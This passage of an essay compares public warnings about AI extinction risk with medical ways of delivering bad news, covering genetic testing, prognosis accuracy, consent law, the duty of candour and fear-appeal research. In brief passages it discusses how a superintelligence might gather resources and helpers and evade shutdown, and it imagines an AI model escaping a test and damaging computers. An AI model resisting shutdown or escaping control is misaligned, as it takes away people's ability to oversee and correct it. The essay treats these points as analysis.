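Speakers can still let people choose how much more to hear. Huntington's clinics offer a useful model because they can tell someone whether they carry the gene without telling them how many times a short stretch of DNA repeats within it. More repeats usually mean earlier symptoms. Counsellors used not to share this number, but under international recommendations from 2013 they may. Hensman Moss and colleagues note that some people want to know whether they carry the gene but not the number of repeats. A journalist could similarly put the main claim and the disagreement about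 it in the opening paragraph, and leave the estimates, dates and descriptions of how people might die to a later section with a clear heading. The opening must be plain enough to count as a warning. A headline about "concerns over AI" would tell readers too little for them to make a sensible choice about whether to read on.

Content labels probably do less than their supporters hope. A 2023 meta-analysis by Victoria Bridgland and colleagues found that trigger warnings made people more anxious beforehand, did not make the material less upsetting, and generally did not lead people to avoid it. The experiments mostly used disturbing stories and pictures, so labels on forecasts about the reader's own future might work differently. A label can be worth having because it lets people choose, but a broadcaster shouldn't count on it to protect anyone.

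Being able to stop learning about a risk matters as much as being able to choose whether to start. *Psychosocial Impact of Huntington's Disease and Incentives to Improve Care* describes how people at risk of Huntington's may leave the testing process at any step and come back years later. Similarly, a news programme can say when it will move on to another subject, and social media companies can let people mute a topic. Recommendation systems do the opposite when they respond to one anxious click with twenty similar posts, which fails to respect a choice the user would probably make if asked.

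### Children and people in acute distress

Clinics generally don't offer the Huntington's test to healthy people under 18. Only 68 of the 9,407 British tests were on people that young. A child who learns the result loses the chance to decide as an adult whether to know it. The Council of Europe also requires doctors to give a child's opinion more weight as the child grows older.

Parents sometimes delay telling their children about an inherited risk. One mother quoted in *Huntington's disease caregivers* had kept the family's risk from her children so that they could spend their twenties following their own plans. She did not know whether she had done the right thing and feared "serious fallout". Her children had also lost the chance to take the test, or to consider it when they thought about having children.

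The case for telling a young child about AI risk is weaker than the case for telling an adult. A seven-year-old can't vote, change careers or do much else in response to a probability of extinction, so parents have good reason not to raise it. But they can't keep the subject secret as they might a family illness, because other children will mention it. If the child asks, a parent can say truthfully that some people worry that AI could become very dangerous, that others disagree, and that many adults are working on the problem. A sixteen-year-old who is choosing what to study has a much stronger claim to the details.

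Adults in acute distress keep their rights, but someone who hasn't slept for three days may not be able to say what they want to know. A genetic counsellor can suggest that such a person wait, since the gene won't change. Very few people urgently need an estimate of AI risk either. A friend or therapist can first help with sleep and any thoughts of suicide, without bringing up the numbers, and still answer honestly if the person asks. Someone who asks for the odds every hour is probably looking for reassurance, and another number is unlikely to provide it.

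## Is an AI warning more like a diagnosis, a consent form or an admission of fault?

People who compare an AI warning to medical bad news seldom say which kind of conversation they mean, although the choice changes what the speaker has to do. A genetic counsellor, an oncologist and a surgeon may each have to tell someone that they could die, but they owe that person different things because they know different amounts and the person can do different things with the news. A hospital that discovers it has been using dirty instruments owes its patients something more, since it caused the danger.

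| Conversation | What the speaker owes | What the listener can do |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed diagnosis | Name the illness, say how sure the doctor is, and offer a prognosis | Choose a treatment and settle their affairs |
| Predictive test | Explain beforehand what the result can show, and give it only to people who want it | Plan ahead, or decline to know |
| Consent before a procedure | Describe the serious risks and the alternatives, including doing nothing | Refuse |
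| Hazard the speaker's organisation created | Tell the people affected promptly, explain what happened and apologise | Get checked, complain, go elsewhere |

### How well doctors forecast death

Doctors are often wrong about when a patient will die, even though a prognosis may sound much more solid than an AI researcher's estimate. Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, telephoned doctors who had just referred patients to hospice care in Chicago and asked how long each patient would live. Only 20% of the 468 forecasts were within about a third of the actual survival time, while 63% were too optimistic and 17% too pessimistic. The doctors gave these forecasts to researchers, not patients, so they weren't softening them out of kindness.

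On average, the doctors in the Chicago study overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3. This average makes the typical error look larger than it was, because predicting a month for someone who dies in three days counts as a tenfold error. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (2016) gives the study's median forecast as 77 days and its median survival as 24 days, a factor of about three.

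In one study, doctors who had known a patient for longer made more mistakes. In a commentary published with it, Julia Smith, an American doctor, described a woman with advanced breast cancer who came into hospital with bleeding in her stomach. Smith expected to stop the bleeding and didn't want to scare her, so she never asked whether the woman would want resuscitation. That night the woman went into shock, and staff put her on a ventilator in intensive care. "My desire to be optimistic prolonged her dying," Smith wrote.

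Doctors predict survival better when researchers ask them for odds than for a date. In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, Stone, Chu and colleagues (2022) collected forecasts for 1,833 people in England and Wales with incurable cancer. On average, the doctors gave a patient a 58% chance of living another 30 days, and 60% of patients lived that long. For 60 days, the forecast and the result were both 43%. The doctors were much worse at predicting what would happen to a particular person. They picked the right range of weeks only about a third of the time, and they predicted just 94 of the 251 deaths that occurred within a week.

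For *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked oncologists to estimate, for each of 102 patients, how long the worst-off tenth of similar patients would live, how long half would live, and how long the best-off tenth would live. The estimates were well calibrated. For example, about 10% of the patients died sooner than their worst-case estimate. An oncologist can use these estimates directly when talking to a patient, much as a surgeon uses the best case/worst case diagram.

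### Must a doctor give the odds?

The main question in the California Supreme Court's *Arato v. Avedon* (1993) was whether doctors have to volunteer such figures. In 1980 a surgeon removing a kidney from Miklos Arato, a 42-year-old electrical contractor, found a tumour on his pancreas. On a form for new patients, Arato ticked a box saying he wanted to be told the truth about his condition. His doctors testified that they told him most people with pancreatic cancer die of it, and that his might well return and would then be incurable. They did not tell him the five-year survival rate, which his family later put at 5 to 10%.

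Arato had months of chemotherapy and radiotherapy and died a year after the operation. His wife and children sued, saying that if he had known the odds he would have refused the treatment, spent the time with them and put his business in order, avoiding large losses. His chief oncologist, Melvin Avedon, answered that patients like Arato "wanted to be told the truth, but did not want a cold shower". The doctors said that neither Arato nor his wife had asked how long he had to live in more than 70 visits.

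The judges sided with the doctors. They refused to require doctors to disclose any particular kind of information and left juries to decide whether a doctor had told a patient what a reasonable person would consider significant. They thought statistics about a large group were of little use in predicting what would happen to one man. They also held that a doctor need not disclose facts merely because they matter to a patient's finances.

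The point about statistics is weaker than it looks. Nobody could have told Arato when he would die, but survival odds of one in ten or worse would have helped him decide how to spend a year. Avedon's practice of waiting for the patient to ask is also hard to defend when the patient has already ticked the box. But some evidence suggests that the figure would not have changed Arato's mind. During the treatment he read in the Los Angeles Times that only 1% of men with his disease lived five years. He took the article to his doctors and carried on with the chemotherapy. His wife testified that one of them told him the figures didn't apply to his case, but the doctor denied this.

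An AI company could borrow Avedon's defence for keeping its own estimates private and argue that the numbers are unreliable and hardly anyone has asked for them. That defence is poor if the company is more like a surgeon than an oncologist.

### A forecast with no past cases

Researchers can measure a doctor's accuracy only because there are many patients and the dates of their deaths are on record. Stone and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and result, so a perfect score is zero. If a doctor gives a patient an 80% chance of living a month, the forecast scores 0.04 (0.2 squared) if the patient lives and 0.64 (0.8 squared) if the patient dies. The doctors' accuracy fell quickly the further ahead they forecast, with a score of 0.016 at one day and 0.183 at two months.

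Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade can't be usefully checked against the outcome, because there is only one humanity and nobody would be left to check if it died out. If people are still here in 2036, that result will fit a forecast of 10% almost as well as a forecast of 1%. *AI and the falling sky* (2024), a paper in the Journal of Medical Ethics by the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, makes the same point by quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction: "We cannot consult actuarial statistics".

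This is also why an AI forecast is a poor match for a predictive test, although both give a healthy person a probability. A counsellor who tells someone they have a 50% chance of carrying the Huntington's gene is relying on the laws of inheritance, which doctors have checked in thousands of families. Hubinger's figure is a measure of how worried one well-informed person is. Anyone presenting it under the rules of predictive testing would have to say so and explain which observations and assumptions it came from.

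Doctors sometimes have to reason without past cases, for example when a disease is so rare that no survival figures exist. They can explain how the disease damages the body, say what they expect and admit that they might be wrong. An AI researcher can likewise describe what the models did in tests and explain why that behaviour might get worse. Outsiders can also score researchers' predictions about nearer events, such as when a model will pass a particular exam. A good record is some evidence of judgement, but cancer doctors' predictions are less accurate two months ahead than one day ahead, and forecasts of AI risk cover a decade.

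Speakers may fear that admitting so much doubt will lose their audience. Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) tested this on 111 members of the British public in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* Each watched two films of the same consultation, about either a headache or a change in bowel habit. The doctor admitted she was unsure of the diagnosis in one film and mentioned no doubt in the other. The researchers estimate that 64% of people prefer the doctor who admits uncertainty. Her admission left viewers more worried, by about one point on a ten-point scale, but the researchers found no clear loss of trust in her or confidence in her competence. The viewers were mostly over 50 and well educated, and none of them was ill, so a frightened patient might react differently.

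### Critics who doubt the illness

Some critics think the diagnosis is wrong. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, written two days after Coxon's resignation, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) believes Coxon's account of what people at the companies think. He defends Coxon against personal attacks and agrees that the companies are guilty of hubris. But he doubts that engineers know much about how the rest of the world works, including how wars work. He writes that even if an AI system were superintelligent, wanted to take over and couldn't be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how it would kill every last person, and he has never seen anyone do so convincingly.

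In his Prospect article *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), Philip Ball also questions who counts as an expert. He complains that journalists assumed the people making the technology knew best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate for years by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He would rather challenge that myth than argue about probabilities.

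Ball and Marcus are right that building a system does not make someone an authority on armies or food supplies. But engineers are the people to ask whether current methods can make a very capable system do as its makers intend. Hubinger, who works on this problem, said there was no plan yet. If he is right, a historian of science can't correct him by examining the industry's myths.

Marcus's demand for a mechanism needs a better answer. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) offers part of one. It cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers repurposed a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. It also points out that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at planning and persuasion, so it would probably find money and helpers and get round attempts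 to switch it off.

That second argument is like predicting that a beginner will lose to a chess grandmaster without being able to name the moves. It is a good reason to expect that people would lose a struggle for control, but a weaker reason to expect that nobody would survive, because killing eight billion people scattered over the planet is much harder than beating them. Marcus's objection therefore counts against "kill all humans" more than against a lasting loss of control, and a careful speaker would give separate estimates for the two.

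Jecker and colleagues object to forecasts of human extinction from AI and to the attention such forecasts get. They retell a Buddhist story in which a fruit falls on a hare's head, the hare concludes that the earth is ending, and deer, buffalo and elephants stampede after it. They worry that dramatic talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is causing now, especially to people who were already disadvantaged, and from other threats to humanity, such as antibiotic-resistant germs. They want people to consider extinction alongside these other problems.

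Swoboda and colleagues reply to four claims behind the charge of distraction. Critics say that extinction talk attracts investment, lets executives dominate the debate, allows companies to steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to do the same. For each claim, they ask whether the effect occurs, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it takes attention from present harms. They find little evidence for most of these links. In 2024, for instance, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The philosophers accept that some trade-offs are real. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models.

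Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge that apocalyptic warnings about AI distract people from its present problems. According to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative on digitalisation, they showed different descriptions of AI risk to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who had read apocalyptic warnings stayed just as concerned about present problems such as bias and lost jobs. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to present ones. She probably did not want to help the doomsayers, since the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes her calling their warnings "sci-fi doom".

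The experiments measured what readers worried about just after reading, not how parliaments spend their time or foundations their money. Both are limited, so the critics could still be right about them. But a doctor who finds a possible tumour while setting a broken leg has to deal with both, and nobody would advise her to withhold the finding in case the patient neglected the leg.

### Surgery on everyone at once

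The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ordinary mortality, and a superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, and under many assumptions his models favour accepting even a high chance of catastrophe. When he posted the paper online, he asked readers not to fixate on the numbers and said that a full answer would have to include important factors he had left out.

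If AI development is like surgery, someone has to get the patient's consent. A man of 80 with a failing heart might accept a one in five chance of death for a cure, but his eight-year-old granddaughter might lose eighty years of life in the same gamble. A surgeon could operate on him and leave her alone, whereas a superintelligence would affect them both. Other people may not regard their own mortality as a disease that justifies risking everyone else's life. Even if the gamble would benefit people on average, that doesn't mean any particular person has agreed to it.

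The consent comparison also removes the protection that *Arato* seemed to offer AI companies. The judges did not require doctors to disclose survival figures, because those figures described the danger from Arato's cancer rather than the risks of his treatment. But when a procedure carries a known risk of death or serious harm, a Californian doctor must say so in plain words, whether or not the patient asks. An extinction risk from building AI is a risk of the procedure, so a company in the surgeon's position would have to disclose it without being asked, and would also have to describe the alternatives, such as building more slowly or stopping.

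Some medical research goes ahead without each patient's consent. Researchers who test treatments for cardiac arrest, for example, can't ask an unconscious patient. Since 1996, American rules have allowed some of these trials if researchers consult the communities where they will take place beforehand, announce their plans publicly and report to independent monitors. Some trials have also let people opt out by wearing a special bracelet. AI developers could consult communities, announce their plans and report to monitors, but individuals couldn't opt out of the effects of a superintelligence. The closest equivalent to refusing would be a law that stopped or limited the work.

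### A danger of the speaker's own making

The duty of candour became law for English hospitals in 2014, after an inquiry into appalling care at Stafford Hospital. It applies when something unintended or unexpected during a patient's care has caused serious harm or could do so. The hospital must tell the patient or the family as soon as it reasonably can, apologise, give a true account of what it knows and explain what it will investigate. It must then put all this in writing. The regulations define an apology as an expression of sorrow or regret, so a hospital can apologise without admitting fault. This helps patients, who get the facts without having to prove negligence first.

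A forecast of catastrophe would not trigger the duty, because nothing has happened yet. An AI model that broke out of a test and damaged someone's computers might trigger it, if a similar law covered software. A closer medical parallel to the forecast is a recall of patients who may have come to harm. In 2014 a whistleblower's secret film appeared to show a dentist in Nottinghamshire treating patients without changing gloves between them or properly cleaning his instruments. The health service wrote to about 22,000 of his former patients, warning that they might have been exposed to infections such as hepatitis and offering blood tests. Most had nothing wrong with them. The letter told people about a small probability of harm, and it came from the organisation responsible for the danger.

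The dentist had stopped treating patients by the time the letters went out. AI companies issue warnings and keep building AI, which their critics find outrageous. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford announcing that its F-150 pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He calls this kind of publicity "doom trolling" and argues that companies that believe their warnings should stop at once and try to stop everyone else, while those that don't are frightening millions of people for money.

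Newport's dilemma leaves out a view that some people at the companies seem to hold, that the danger is real but someone more careless would take over the work if they left. Ford could not use that excuse, because a recall would end the danger from its own burning trucks, whereas one AI company's withdrawal would not end the danger if its rivals carried on. The excuse is also very convenient for shareholders. It would be more believable from a company that openly asked for rules binding both itself and its rivals, and accepted some sacrifice in the meantime.

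Even if Newport is right that the companies should stop, it doesn't follow that they should keep quiet about the risk if they carry on. He asks them to act like ordinary consumer businesses and to affirm that they have no intention of causing existential damage. But the public would learn nothing about the risk from a statement of intentions, just as knowing that Ford doesn't mean to burn its customers doesn't tell them how likely a fire is. Such a reassurance could easily have the same effect as De Bernardinis's "no danger" in L'Aquila. One reader replied to Newport that oil companies faced a similar choice in the 1970s and went to great lengths to conceal what their product was doing to the climate, which few people now think was the more honourable course.

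Newport also says that companies could build very useful products from today's generative AI without heading toward catastrophe. If he is right, this matters more than his dilemma, because a surgeon has to tell a patient about any safer alternative before asking them to sign a consent form.

In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, the communication scholar Michael Serazio (2026) writes that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it. He doesn't accuse anyone of lying. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering selling shares to the public, and investors who pay enormous prices want to hear that the technology is very powerful. He says that a technology able to end civilisation can surely do everyday tasks such as answering emails. Marcus goes further, saying that investors put in billions more every time someone warns of extinction.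 Swoboda and colleagues see no evidence for this. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation.

Serazio's claim is plausible, but it gives the public little help in deciding whether to believe the warning. A hospital that recalls patients for a blood test also protects itself from lawsuits, but the patients should still have the test. Because the warning may also be a sales pitch, the public has reason to check it with someone who gains nothing by the answer.

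### Second opinions and declared interests

Christakis and Lamont found that doctors who knew a patient well made worse forecasts, so they suggested that doctors seek second opinions on prognosis from experienced colleagues with no personal investment in the outcome. Closeness could also make forecasts too gloomy, with the odds of that error rising by 12% for each extra year a doctor had known the patient. Critics suspect that closeness makes AI researchers too alarmed, or at least too impressed by their own work. But a commenter on one forum suspected the opposite, that the labs hire and keep people who are unusually optimistic. Nobody has measured which way the bias runs at the labs, so even people who trust the insiders have a reason to want outside forecasts.

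A second opinion is useful only if the second doctor can see the scan. An outside expert who has seen only a company's published products can comment on the general argument but not on what its unreleased models did in tests. A useful second opinion on AI would need access to those models and results, payment that did not depend on the company's approval, and freedom to publish. Even that opinion might not settle much. Swoboda and colleagues note that Hinton and Yann LeCun, another founder of the field, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one camp of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. A patient whose doctors disagree can ask for another biopsy, but no existing test could show whether Hinton or LeCun is right.

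Medicine also has rules about disclosing interests. In *Moore v Regents of the University of California* (1990), John Moore's doctors had removed his spleen to treat leukaemia and then used the cells to develop a patented cell line, without telling him they stood to profit. In *Arato* the California Supreme Court restated the rule from *Moore* that a doctor must disclose research or economic interests that may affect his judgement, even if they have nothing to do with the patient's health. Under this rule, AI researchers would state their employer, shares and funding along with any forecast, and so would people paid to say the danger is exaggerated. Jecker and colleagues add that interests need not be financial, because loyalty to friends or to a movement can bias people without their noticing. The paper mentions effective altruism, a movement that has put much of its effort into preventing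 extinction.

Disclosing a conflict of interest is a weak remedy by itself. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the guess was too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the guessers did not discount their advice enough. Medical journals and drug regulators therefore sometimes exclude people with large conflicts of interest.

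Excluding everyone with shares in an AI company from the public debate would silence the people who know most, including those most willing to admit their fears. It would be better for company staff to report what they have seen and what they believe, and for people with no stake to produce the official estimate. An independent body could also ask the staff of every company the same question each year and publish the anonymous results. That would reveal insiders' fears more reliably than waiting for one of them to resign.

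### The hospice worker and the optimist

At the end of 2025, Boaz Barak, a computer science professor who works on alignment at OpenAI, tried to comfort younger readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people expect an AI catastrophe. His post, *You will be OK*, replied to a young man who had written about turning 20 in what might be the last years before the apocalypse. Without denying the risk, Barak argued that if there is some chance of doom you can't control, you should spend your energy on the remaining possibilities. He noted that Americans and Russians raised families during decades of nuclear threat, and said people should take sensible precautions, such as wearing a seat belt, and then put the danger out of their minds.

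Many readers objected to the title. One pointed out that "you will be OK" is a claim of fact, while most of the post was advice on how to live, and that useful advice can't make the claim true. On 1 January Barak added a note saying he meant the title as a prediction of the most likely outcome and as a working assumption for daily life. He admitted that adding "most likely" would have made it more accurate. Another reader compared him to someone on a hill saying everything would be fine as a tsunami approached the village below. Barak answered that if the danger was extinction, he was standing on a two-inch mound of sand on the same beach.

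One commenter recommended the peace that people with terminal cancer sometimes find, and Barak replied that he didn't think the probability of doom was high enough to justify the comparison. Another commenter, who had worked with hospice patients, wrote that the patients most at peace were usually the ones who had most fully accepted what was coming. To this commenter, the young man's post read like healthy grieving, and answering it with what amounted to "it's fine, the experts got this" seemed disingenuous, paternalistic and "a recipe for denialism". The commenter argued that doctors tell patients the good and the bad about every option because treatment decisions should not be left to the experts.

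Barak again called the hospice comparison "very off the mark". He thought nuclear war was a closer comparison but still misleading, because a nuclear war either happens or doesn't, whereas people already feel the effects of AI and will feel many more, mostly good ones in his opinion.

Both of them were partly right. A doctor who told a patient "you will be OK" when she meant "you will probably be OK" would be misleading the patient, as Barak in effect conceded in his note. But hospice care is for people who will soon die of their disease whatever anyone does, and even those who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in four don't think one is inevitable. The former hospice worker also drew on two different conversations, one about acceptance, which suits a patient with no treatments left, and one about the good and the bad of every option, which is for a patient who still has a choice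 to make. The worry that denial lets business as usual continue makes sense only if something could still change the result.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether the outcome can still change, and who could change it. Barak's advice begins with a risk "beyond your control", which is accurate for most readers acting alone. Another commenter replied with a joke in which a ship's crew reports an 80% chance of hitting an iceberg and the captain tells them to concentrate on the 20%. A sailor protests that thinking about the 80% might help them steer. But Barak had also told readers to hold governments and companies, including his own, to account, so he was not asking them to leave the problem to those in charge. His comparison with nuclear war fits that advice better than his title does, because most people during the Cold War lived without constant dread, and some of them also campaigned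 for the treaties that limited the weapons.

It is uncertain how long people will be able to steer AI. Swoboda and colleagues examine a popular argument that humanity will meet several checkpoints at which it can stop a dangerous AI. The simplest is the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer: "don't build one". They doubt that the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists, such as switching it off or denying it weapons, would be much use against something that plans better than we do. If they are right, the public is like a patient being asked for consent until someone builds such a system, and the hospice comparison would become accurate only afterwards.

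## Which steps still work when the audience is millions of strangers?

Ruth's doctor could follow SPIKES, the six-step protocol for breaking bad news, because Ruth was in the room. He asked her what she expected, saw her look at the floor, and waited before going on. Coxon couldn't see the people who read his warning about AI. Most of SPIKES is asking questions and responding to the answers, which nobody can do with an audience of millions. But someone addressing strangers can sometimes achieve the purpose of a step in another way.

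### Borrowing from doctors to talk about the climate

Nobody appears to have published a version of SPIKES for warnings about AI. The nearest precedents concern climate change, another danger that experts forecast and one person can do little about. Sara Peach, senior editor at Yale Climate Connections, writes a climate advice column. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Reporter explains local effects of climate change through advice column* (2019), a reader called Mark in Charleston, South Carolina, asked her how to tell people there about rising seas without driving them to anger or despair. Her answer drew on the method doctors use to tell patients they have cancer.

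A Chatham University blog post summarises her advice. Mark should prepare, find out what the other person already knows, ask whether they want to hear more, explain, respond to their feelings, and make a plan. He should speak only two or three sentences at a time so that the other person can ask questions. The post suggests starting with an easy topic, such as how long the person has lived in the area, and working up to the causes of local floods.

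Two doctors, Archer and Mahoney (2026), also recommend palliative care methods in *How palliative care improves climate change communication*. They tell doctors to begin with listening, empathy and the patient's sense of being able to act. Like Peach, they have a conversation in mind, so neither precedent shows how to write a warning for millions. Nobody appears to have tested whether this approach helps people understand climate change better or do more about it.

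Palliative care specialists have found that talking to the public takes different skills from talking to patients. In GeriPal's *Evidence Based Messaging for Serious Illness Care*, Marian Grant and Tony Back discuss why clinicians who already explain things with empathy need separate help with public messages. They reviewed research on what laypeople think of palliative care and hospices, and used it to build a toolkit. If these specialists needed research to explain their own work to the public, AI researchers probably do too.

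The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has six principles for communicating with large audiences in a crisis: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. Empathy and action match the last two steps of SPIKES, but "be first" conflicts with the protocol's careful preparation. The CDC wants officials to speak quickly because people tend to hold on to the first account they hear. That makes sense in an outbreak, when hours matter, but someone issuing a ten-year forecast can usually spend a few weeks preparing. Most research on the principles has examined how agencies communicated in past emergencies, and few studies have tested whether following the principles makes messages work better.

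### Preparing for an audience nobody can see

In the Setting step, the doctor finds a private room and asks whether the patient would like someone with them. Coxon's readers came across his post in bed, on a bus or at work. He couldn't change that, but anyone planning a warning can choose who delivers it and who will be ready to answer questions. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *10 research backed tips for climate communication* (2024) advises finding out whom a community trusts and choosing a messenger on that basis. A government about to publish a forecast could brief family doctors, teachers and local reporters first. A researcher who resigns has fewer helpers, but he can publish answers to the obvious questions along with the warning. Coxon gave interviews from the day he posted, but presenters asked the questions, not frightened readers.

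For the Perception step, surveys can partly replace asking each person what they already know. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

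Someone who had seen these figures would know that many readers already distrusted the companies, and might guess that those readers would dismiss talk of extinction as hype. Coxon's claim that the people building AI "earnestly" believe in the danger addresses that suspicion, whether or not he intended it to.

Surveys can also keep a speaker from preparing for the wrong audience. Peach pointed out that around 80% of Americans are worried about climate change, undecided or uninformed, so Mark had little reason to expect an argument with a determined denier. But a survey shows only how common each view is. The doctor learned that Ruth expected physiotherapy, whereas someone writing a post about AI has to write both for people who have never heard of the danger and for people who already lie awake worrying about it.

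### Asking permission and giving the news

The Invitation step mostly disappears, because readers learn the main point before they can decline to hear it. Coxon's most widely quoted post contained both the deadline and the prospect of everyone dying. A writer can still save the details for later or wait for people to ask. Peach's column reaches a large audience, but she writes it in response to a reader who wanted to know. Phone-in programmes and public question sessions work the same way.

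The Knowledge step carries over better than any other. A writer can prepare readers for bad news as easily as a doctor prepares a patient, and plain words work just as well in print. A writer can't stop to check what readers have understood, but could test a draft before publishing it. The writer could show it to thirty people who don't follow AI and ask each of them what they would tell their family about it, as Baile suggests doctors ask patients. If ten of them answer that ChatGPT is about to kill people, the draft needs revising.

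Coxon's sentence was admirably plain, but "could" can mean a chance of one in a hundred or nine in ten, and "the people building AI" might mean all of them or only the ones he knew. He was also describing a future superintelligence, which a hurried reader could easily miss. Emily Forlini's complaint in Fortune was partly about this step. She quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting", and wanted screenshots, emails or examples of leaders ignoring warning signs. Such evidence would have helped readers judge his charge that the companies were acting irresponsibly. It would have done less to support his claim about what insiders believe, which several of them confirmed the same week.

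### After people have read it

Ruth's doctor can respond to her silence, but Coxon had too many readers to respond to each of them. A writer can try to name readers' feelings in advance, but "You must be terrified" would be wrong for most of them, because some will be angry, some bored, and a few relieved that the news is no worse. Writers are safer describing their own feelings or saying that some people will find the news upsetting.

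The response has to come from people who know the reader. Forlini's friend took her question to someone she knew who covered AI rather than to Coxon. Doctors rely on similar help. According to Chatham University, Peach noted that many doctors talk to relatives about how to support the patient. A public warning could include a few lines of advice for readers whose friends or children are upset by it, and a government could give doctors and helplines the same advice before publishing a forecast.

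There is some reason to think a promise of support would help. In the Dutch experiment with a filmed consultation, women who heard the doctor promise support calmed down faster. But a doctor can provide that support, while someone who writes "you are not alone" to millions of strangers and has no further contact with them hasn't committed to any particular help.

### Giving people something to do

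In the Strategy step, Ruth and her doctor agree on a plan. People who warn the public about AI leave out this step more often than any other, and it also has the most relevant research. For decades, psychologists have tested "fear appeals", messages that frighten people about a danger to persuade them to act on it.

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 127 articles covering 27,372 people. Each study compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who saw a frightening message with those of people who saw a milder one or none. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, so the typical person in the frightened group moved further in the recommended direction than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was larger, at 0.43, when messages told people that the recommended action would work or that they could manage it. Messages also worked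 better when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired.

This suggests that alarming the public doesn't always make people give up, but most of the studies didn't measure how frightened anyone was. In Medical Xpress's *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said they had compared more frightening content with less frightening content, and she advised against relying on fear alone. Changing what people intend is also easier than changing what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one study that recorded whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening version made no difference.

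Researchers disagree about how much the effect of a frightening message depends on efficacy, people's belief that they can do something useful. *Threatening communication*, a stricter reanalysis that Peters, Ruiter and Kok published in 2013, kept only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour. Just six studies qualified, but they are the ones designed to answer this question. In them, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. An earlier review, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), found that frightening messages could also make people defensive, so that they avoided the subject or resented the message.

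*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) pooled 158 comparisons, many of them from the 2015 analysis, to separate the effect of telling people that a recommended action works from the effect of telling them that they can do it. Frightening messages had an effect of 0.35 when they told people that the action works, and 0.18 when they didn't mention whether it works. Telling people that they could do it made almost no difference (0.29 with the reassurance, 0.31 without). This second result is less secure, because only one study had varied the two kinds of statement separately.

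On this evidence, telling readers "you can easily write to your representative" probably does little for those who doubt that writing achieves anything. Coxon's readers needed a reason to think that a ban on making models more capable could be agreed and would reduce the danger. That is much harder to provide than evidence that a tetanus vaccine prevents tetanus. The effect of frightening messages also varied by subject, from 0.55 for cancer and 0.52 for vaccines and other diseases to only 0.06 for environmental and social problems. A cancer test protects the woman who has it, but driving less does almost nothing to protect the driver from climate change. AI is more like climate change in this respect, so extinction warnings probably have a smaller effect than the average of 0.29.

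Bigsby and Albarracín's figures give speakers some reason not to make up for this by exaggerating what a petition can do. Messages that cast doubt on whether the recommended action works had an effect of 0.23, no worse than messages that left the question out, so a campaigner can probably admit that a ban might fail without losing the audience. Messages that said the action would be difficult had an effect of only 0.09, so admitting difficulty may be more discouraging, but that estimate comes from fewer than 600 people.

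One reader can't get a ban passed, so the action has to be something people do together. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health recommends telling people that others are already acting. Many people may also agree without saying so. In a 2016 survey reported by Columbia Journalism Review, 67% of Americans were very or moderately interested in climate change, but only 5% heard people they knew discuss it at least once a week. Edward Maibach, who worked on the survey, calls this a "spiral of silence", in which people who would like to talk about the subject stay quiet because nobody else seems to be discussing it. If the same is true of AI, raising it with a neighbour is a useful first step that anyone can take.

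### Does talk of extinction build a movement?

Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners should mostly stop trying to mobilise the public with talk of extinction, because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers they can't connect to their own lives. They also point out that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after prominent scientists and executives signed a statement about the risk in 2023.

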